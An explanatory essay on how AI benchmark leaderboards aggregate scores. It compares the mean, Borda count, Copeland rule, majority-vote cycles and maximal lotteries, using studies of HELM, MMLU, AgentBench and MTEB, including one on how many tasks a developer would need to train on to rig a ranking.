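Zhang and Hardt tested eleven benchmarks that rank models by win rate. One tests code, three are versions of HELM, a framework for testing language models, and seven come from HEIM, a related benchmark for models that generate images. HELM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists metrics for efficiency, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy.

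For each benchmark, they ranked the top fifth of the models against one another. They then searched the remaining models for a group whose addition would change that ranking most. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved at least half of the largest possible distance. For HEIM, that is only two places, because the top fifth of its 26 models contains five.

Rankings again tended to be less stable on benchmarks whose tasks differed more in how they ordered the models. The correlation was 0.61 for the share of pairs that swapped and 0.50 for the largest move, well below the figures for benchmarks that average scores. Zhang and Hardt think missing scores, which they had to estimate, may explain part of the difference.

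A search for the most disruptive additions does not show what happens when models arrive for ordinary reasons. The experiment in *Vote'n'Rank* comes closer, because it added systems in random order. As the leaderboard grew from two systems to its full size, new systems changed the order of earlier ones this many times on average:

| Rule | GLUE (30 systems) | SuperGLUE (22 systems) |
|---|---|---|
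| Mean score | 0 | 0 |
| Borda count | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Copeland rule | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The Copeland rule turns majority votes into a ranking. Each model's score is the number of models it beats minus the number that beat it. A new model cannot affect the vote between two others, but it can change their Copeland scores by beating one and losing to the other.

Adding a weak model can also change the order of the top models on a real leaderboard. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on high-school world history by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude dropped in the speed ranking. The researchers found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

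The mean's perfect record in these tests does not show that its rankings are right. If the relative units of the tasks are arbitrary, the rankings can stay stable for years without reflecting anything that matters. The Borda count's instability is at least visible, but it is a practical nuisance because leaderboards add models much more often than they change their marking schemes.

### When majority votes form cycles

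Gordienko and colleagues studied how often majority voting fails to give a ranking. Their voters are metrics, not tasks. On MMLU's formal logic questions, for example, three models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Output length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and outputs are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A search over combinations of three accuracy and efficiency metrics found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

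That figure counts a subject if any combination produces a cycle, so it overstates how often a designer would meet one. Across 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65 per cent of cases, against 66.64 per cent for random rankings. With three metrics, the result depended heavily on which ones they were:

| Metrics | Consistent majority rankings |
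|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 100% |
| Two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric | 99.94% |
| One accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics | 80.84% |

Gordienko and colleagues examine three conditions that each rule out cycles, provided in the first two cases that the number of metrics is odd. The first is that the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric ranks them lower the farther they are from its top model in either direction. The second is that any group of three or more models can be split into two parts so that each metric ranks one part entirely above the other. The third is that any two metrics rank at most one pair of models differently. The third condition rules out the cycle among P, Q and R because that cycle needs orders such as P, Q, R and Q, R, P, which differ on two pairs. At least one of the conditions held in all 57 subjects for 1,620 of the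 3,486 combinations of models and metrics.

The perfect result for accuracy metrics is not very reassuring, because these metrics all check whether a model's answer matches the correct one and differ only in how much extra text or variation in format they allow. They already agree, so a vote among them has few disagreements to resolve. Most of the model sets were also small, and the conditions held less often in larger ones, so a leaderboard with dozens of models may have more cycles.

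A cycle doesn't always prevent someone from choosing a model. Gordienko and colleagues also tested 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection for machine learning. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 40 of them. On another 21, one model beat every other despite a cycle among lower-ranked models. On 18 of the remaining 19, majority voting produced a shortlist of models that each beat every model outside the list. The researchers suggest choosing from such a shortlist by the application's main priority, for example by taking the most accurate model.

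### Voting-as-Evaluation

Lanctot and colleagues propose to treat the evaluation of AI agents as an election, an approach they call Voting-as-Evaluation. They compare voting rules by three properties:

- **Condorcet consistency:** a model that beats every other by majority comes first.
- **Population consistency:** a model that comes first on each of two separate sets of tasks also comes first on the combined set.
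- **Clone consistency:** adding near-copies of a model does not change the result.

Of the three properties, the Borda count has only population consistency. No deterministic rule can have both Condorcet consistency and population consistency. Maximal lotteries have all three properties, and Lanctot and colleagues consider them particularly suitable for evaluation.

To turn the lotteries into a full ranking, they remove the models that have a positive probability, calculate a new lottery for the rest, and repeat. Within each round, a higher probability means a higher score. In the nine-task example, this puts R above Q, although Q beats R on seven tasks. R has the higher probability because it is the only model that beats P. Without P, Q would rank above R. The order of two models can therefore depend on which other models are present, as Arrow's theorem leads us to expect.

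Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to the eight agents and 54 Atari games on which they also tested Nash averaging. No two games ranked the agents in the same order, yet all nine rules put the agent Rainbow first. Only A3C's position relative to the other agents depended on the rule. It did best under rules that reward first places, because it won many games but did poorly in others. Adding a human player and an agent that moves at random left the original order almost unchanged.

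In Lanctot and colleagues' comparison of models on AgentBench, GPT-4 came first under every rule. Repeated maximal lotteries also clearly separated text-davinci-002 from text-bison-001, which were only 0.07 apart on the benchmark's own weighted average. Once the five strongest models had been removed, text-davinci-002 beat each remaining model on more tasks than it lost.

These tests were easy in one respect, because Rainbow and GPT-4 each beat every rival by majority and any Condorcet-consistent rule therefore had to choose them.

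Lanctot and colleagues ran a harder test on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, treating each game as a voter that ranks its players. They ranked the players on most of the games and used those rankings to predict the order of finish in the others. Compared with Elo ratings, the Copeland rule gave better predictions and the Borda count gave worse ones. The choice of ordinal rule can therefore matter as much as the decision to use one.

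### Training on the test

A developer can raise a model's score on a task by training it on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place. It assumes that the model then gets a perfect score on those tasks and that nothing else changes. For the typical model, the numbers are:

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
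|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean is easy to manipulate because a large gain on one task can make up for small deficits on many others. A model that scores 30 out of 100 on a task can gain up to 70 points by improving on it. Under the mean win rate, it can at most overtake every other model on that task. A leader that beats most models on most tasks will still be ahead, so the developer has to train on almost the whole benchmark to catch up.

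The typical model is far from first place, and cheating may matter more among models near the top. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (about 14 per cent) could come first under the mean by training on five subjects or fewer, against one (5 per cent) under the win rate. Both counts include the existing leader, which needs no training, so under the win rate no other model could come first this way.

The study also proves that finding the smallest set of tasks is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, since standard software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks.

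The calculation assumes a fixed list of competing models. A developer who can add models to the leaderboard can also manipulate the win rate that way, just as adding E and H changed A's win rate. The win rate therefore suits a benchmark whose organisers control which models they include but cannot check what developers trained them on.

It resists inflated scores because it limits how much any single gain can count. It limits genuine gains in exactly the same way.

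### Tiny leads and huge leads

In the running example, B ranks first only because it scored one point more than A on Proofs. If A had scored 12 there instead of 10, it would have beaten B on two of the three tasks, and the Borda count would have been 4 for A and 3 for B, although A's mean score would have risen by only two thirds of a point. If Proofs has 100 questions, each of these scores has a standard error of about three points, so luck could easily decide the order.

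Gordienko and colleagues measured this kind of instability by repeatedly resampling the MMLU questions, using accuracy, time and output length as the metrics. In cases where the majority ranking was consistent to begin with, the winner still beat every other model in 87.1 per cent of the samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6 per cent.

Rankings also omit the size of a lead. If A had scored 81 on Exam instead of 90, the models' ranking on every task would be the same. But if Mara divides her requests evenly among the three kinds, A would answer 46.3 per cent of them correctly instead of 49.3, and B would be better for her, at 49.0. Since the rankings don't change, no ordinal rule can choose the right model for her in both cases.

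In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a general result of this kind about training language models on human feedback. Developers usually show people two answers to a prompt and record which one they prefer. Suppose one model gives slightly better answers to two prompts, and another avoids a dangerous medical error on a third. The first model wins two of the three comparisons. But if the small improvements are worth 0.2 each and avoiding the error is worth 100, the second model is far better.

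Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices between answers to the same prompt can always find the most preferred of the available models. Two developers might agree about the better answer to every prompt but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompts matter most. Their data would be identical, so any such method would give them both the same model, which would be the wrong one for at least one of them.

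Developers often try to infer how strong people's preferences are from how frequently they choose one answer over another. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice. The frequencies are almost the same, although the second improvement matters far more. Win rates have the same weakness, because a model can win consistently by small amounts.

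Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for the better answer. Five people gave more than 25,000 of these judgements, which took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than simple choices. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices. This shows that the amounts were not just noise, but the comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the quantity it had to predict. The payments were also hypothetical. To make the amounts comparable between people, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which brings back the assumptions of the equal-variance rule.

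Their theorem concerns the preferences of a single developer, so it is closer to Mara's problem than to the town's. It shows that someone who has to make trade-offs needs to know the size of gains, but not that benchmark scores contain the right information. Accuracy counts a trivial error and a dangerous one equally, so a mean score ignores how serious errors are within each task, just as a win rate ignores the size of gains across tasks.

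### What HELM and MTEB chose

HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tests use different metrics, which its designers thought it wrong to average. In 2025 a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, used mean scores instead. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* reports two reasons for the change. The win rate depends on which models are compared, and it is sensitive to small variations in scores.

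Later HELM leaderboards also report mean scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) averages seven benchmarks of Arabic, and the HELM Long Context leaderboard of September 2025 averages five tests of how well models handle very long texts. Stanford CRFM published the separate scores of 11 models on the long-text tests, so we can calculate what the Borda count would have given. The five models with the highest means are:

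| Model | Mean score | Borda count (half a point for a tie) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 35 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 33.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 36 |

GPT-4.1 leads either way, but GPT-4.1 mini drops from second place to fifth under the Borda count, and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth to second. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tests, by 7, 0.7 and 0.1 percentage points, and loses the other two by four and nine points. Each test had 100 items, so the 0.1-point lead is almost certainly too small to mean anything, which supports the concern in HELM about small variations.

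Mixed metrics are still a concern, though. Four of the tests measure how often or how closely a model gives the required answer. The fifth scores summaries of novels by how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary, and all 11 models scored between 0.11 and 0.18 on it. On one of the question-answering tests, the scores ran from 0.56 to 0.88, a range almost five times as wide. The summaries therefore have little effect on the mean, although nobody decided that summarizing matters less than answering questions.

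MTEB, by contrast, ranks embedding models by Borda count. These models turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. MTEB's multilingual extension, *MMTEB*, has more than 500 tasks in ten categories and covers over 250 languages. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calls MTEB the most notable leaderboard that uses the Borda count directly.

Results in this format also include averages. CodeSOTA's *Embeddings* describes a table that one developer published in November 2025. The table lists ten models by Borda rank and gives each model's mean over tasks and mean over task types. The Borda order differs from the order by mean over tasks, so readers can see where the choice of rule changes the ranking.

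The Borda count is easier to defend with 500 tasks than with five. Tiny leads due to luck favor different models on different tasks, so they largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks. But the effect of adding models may not cancel out, because a group of similar models can rank between the same two rivals on task after task.
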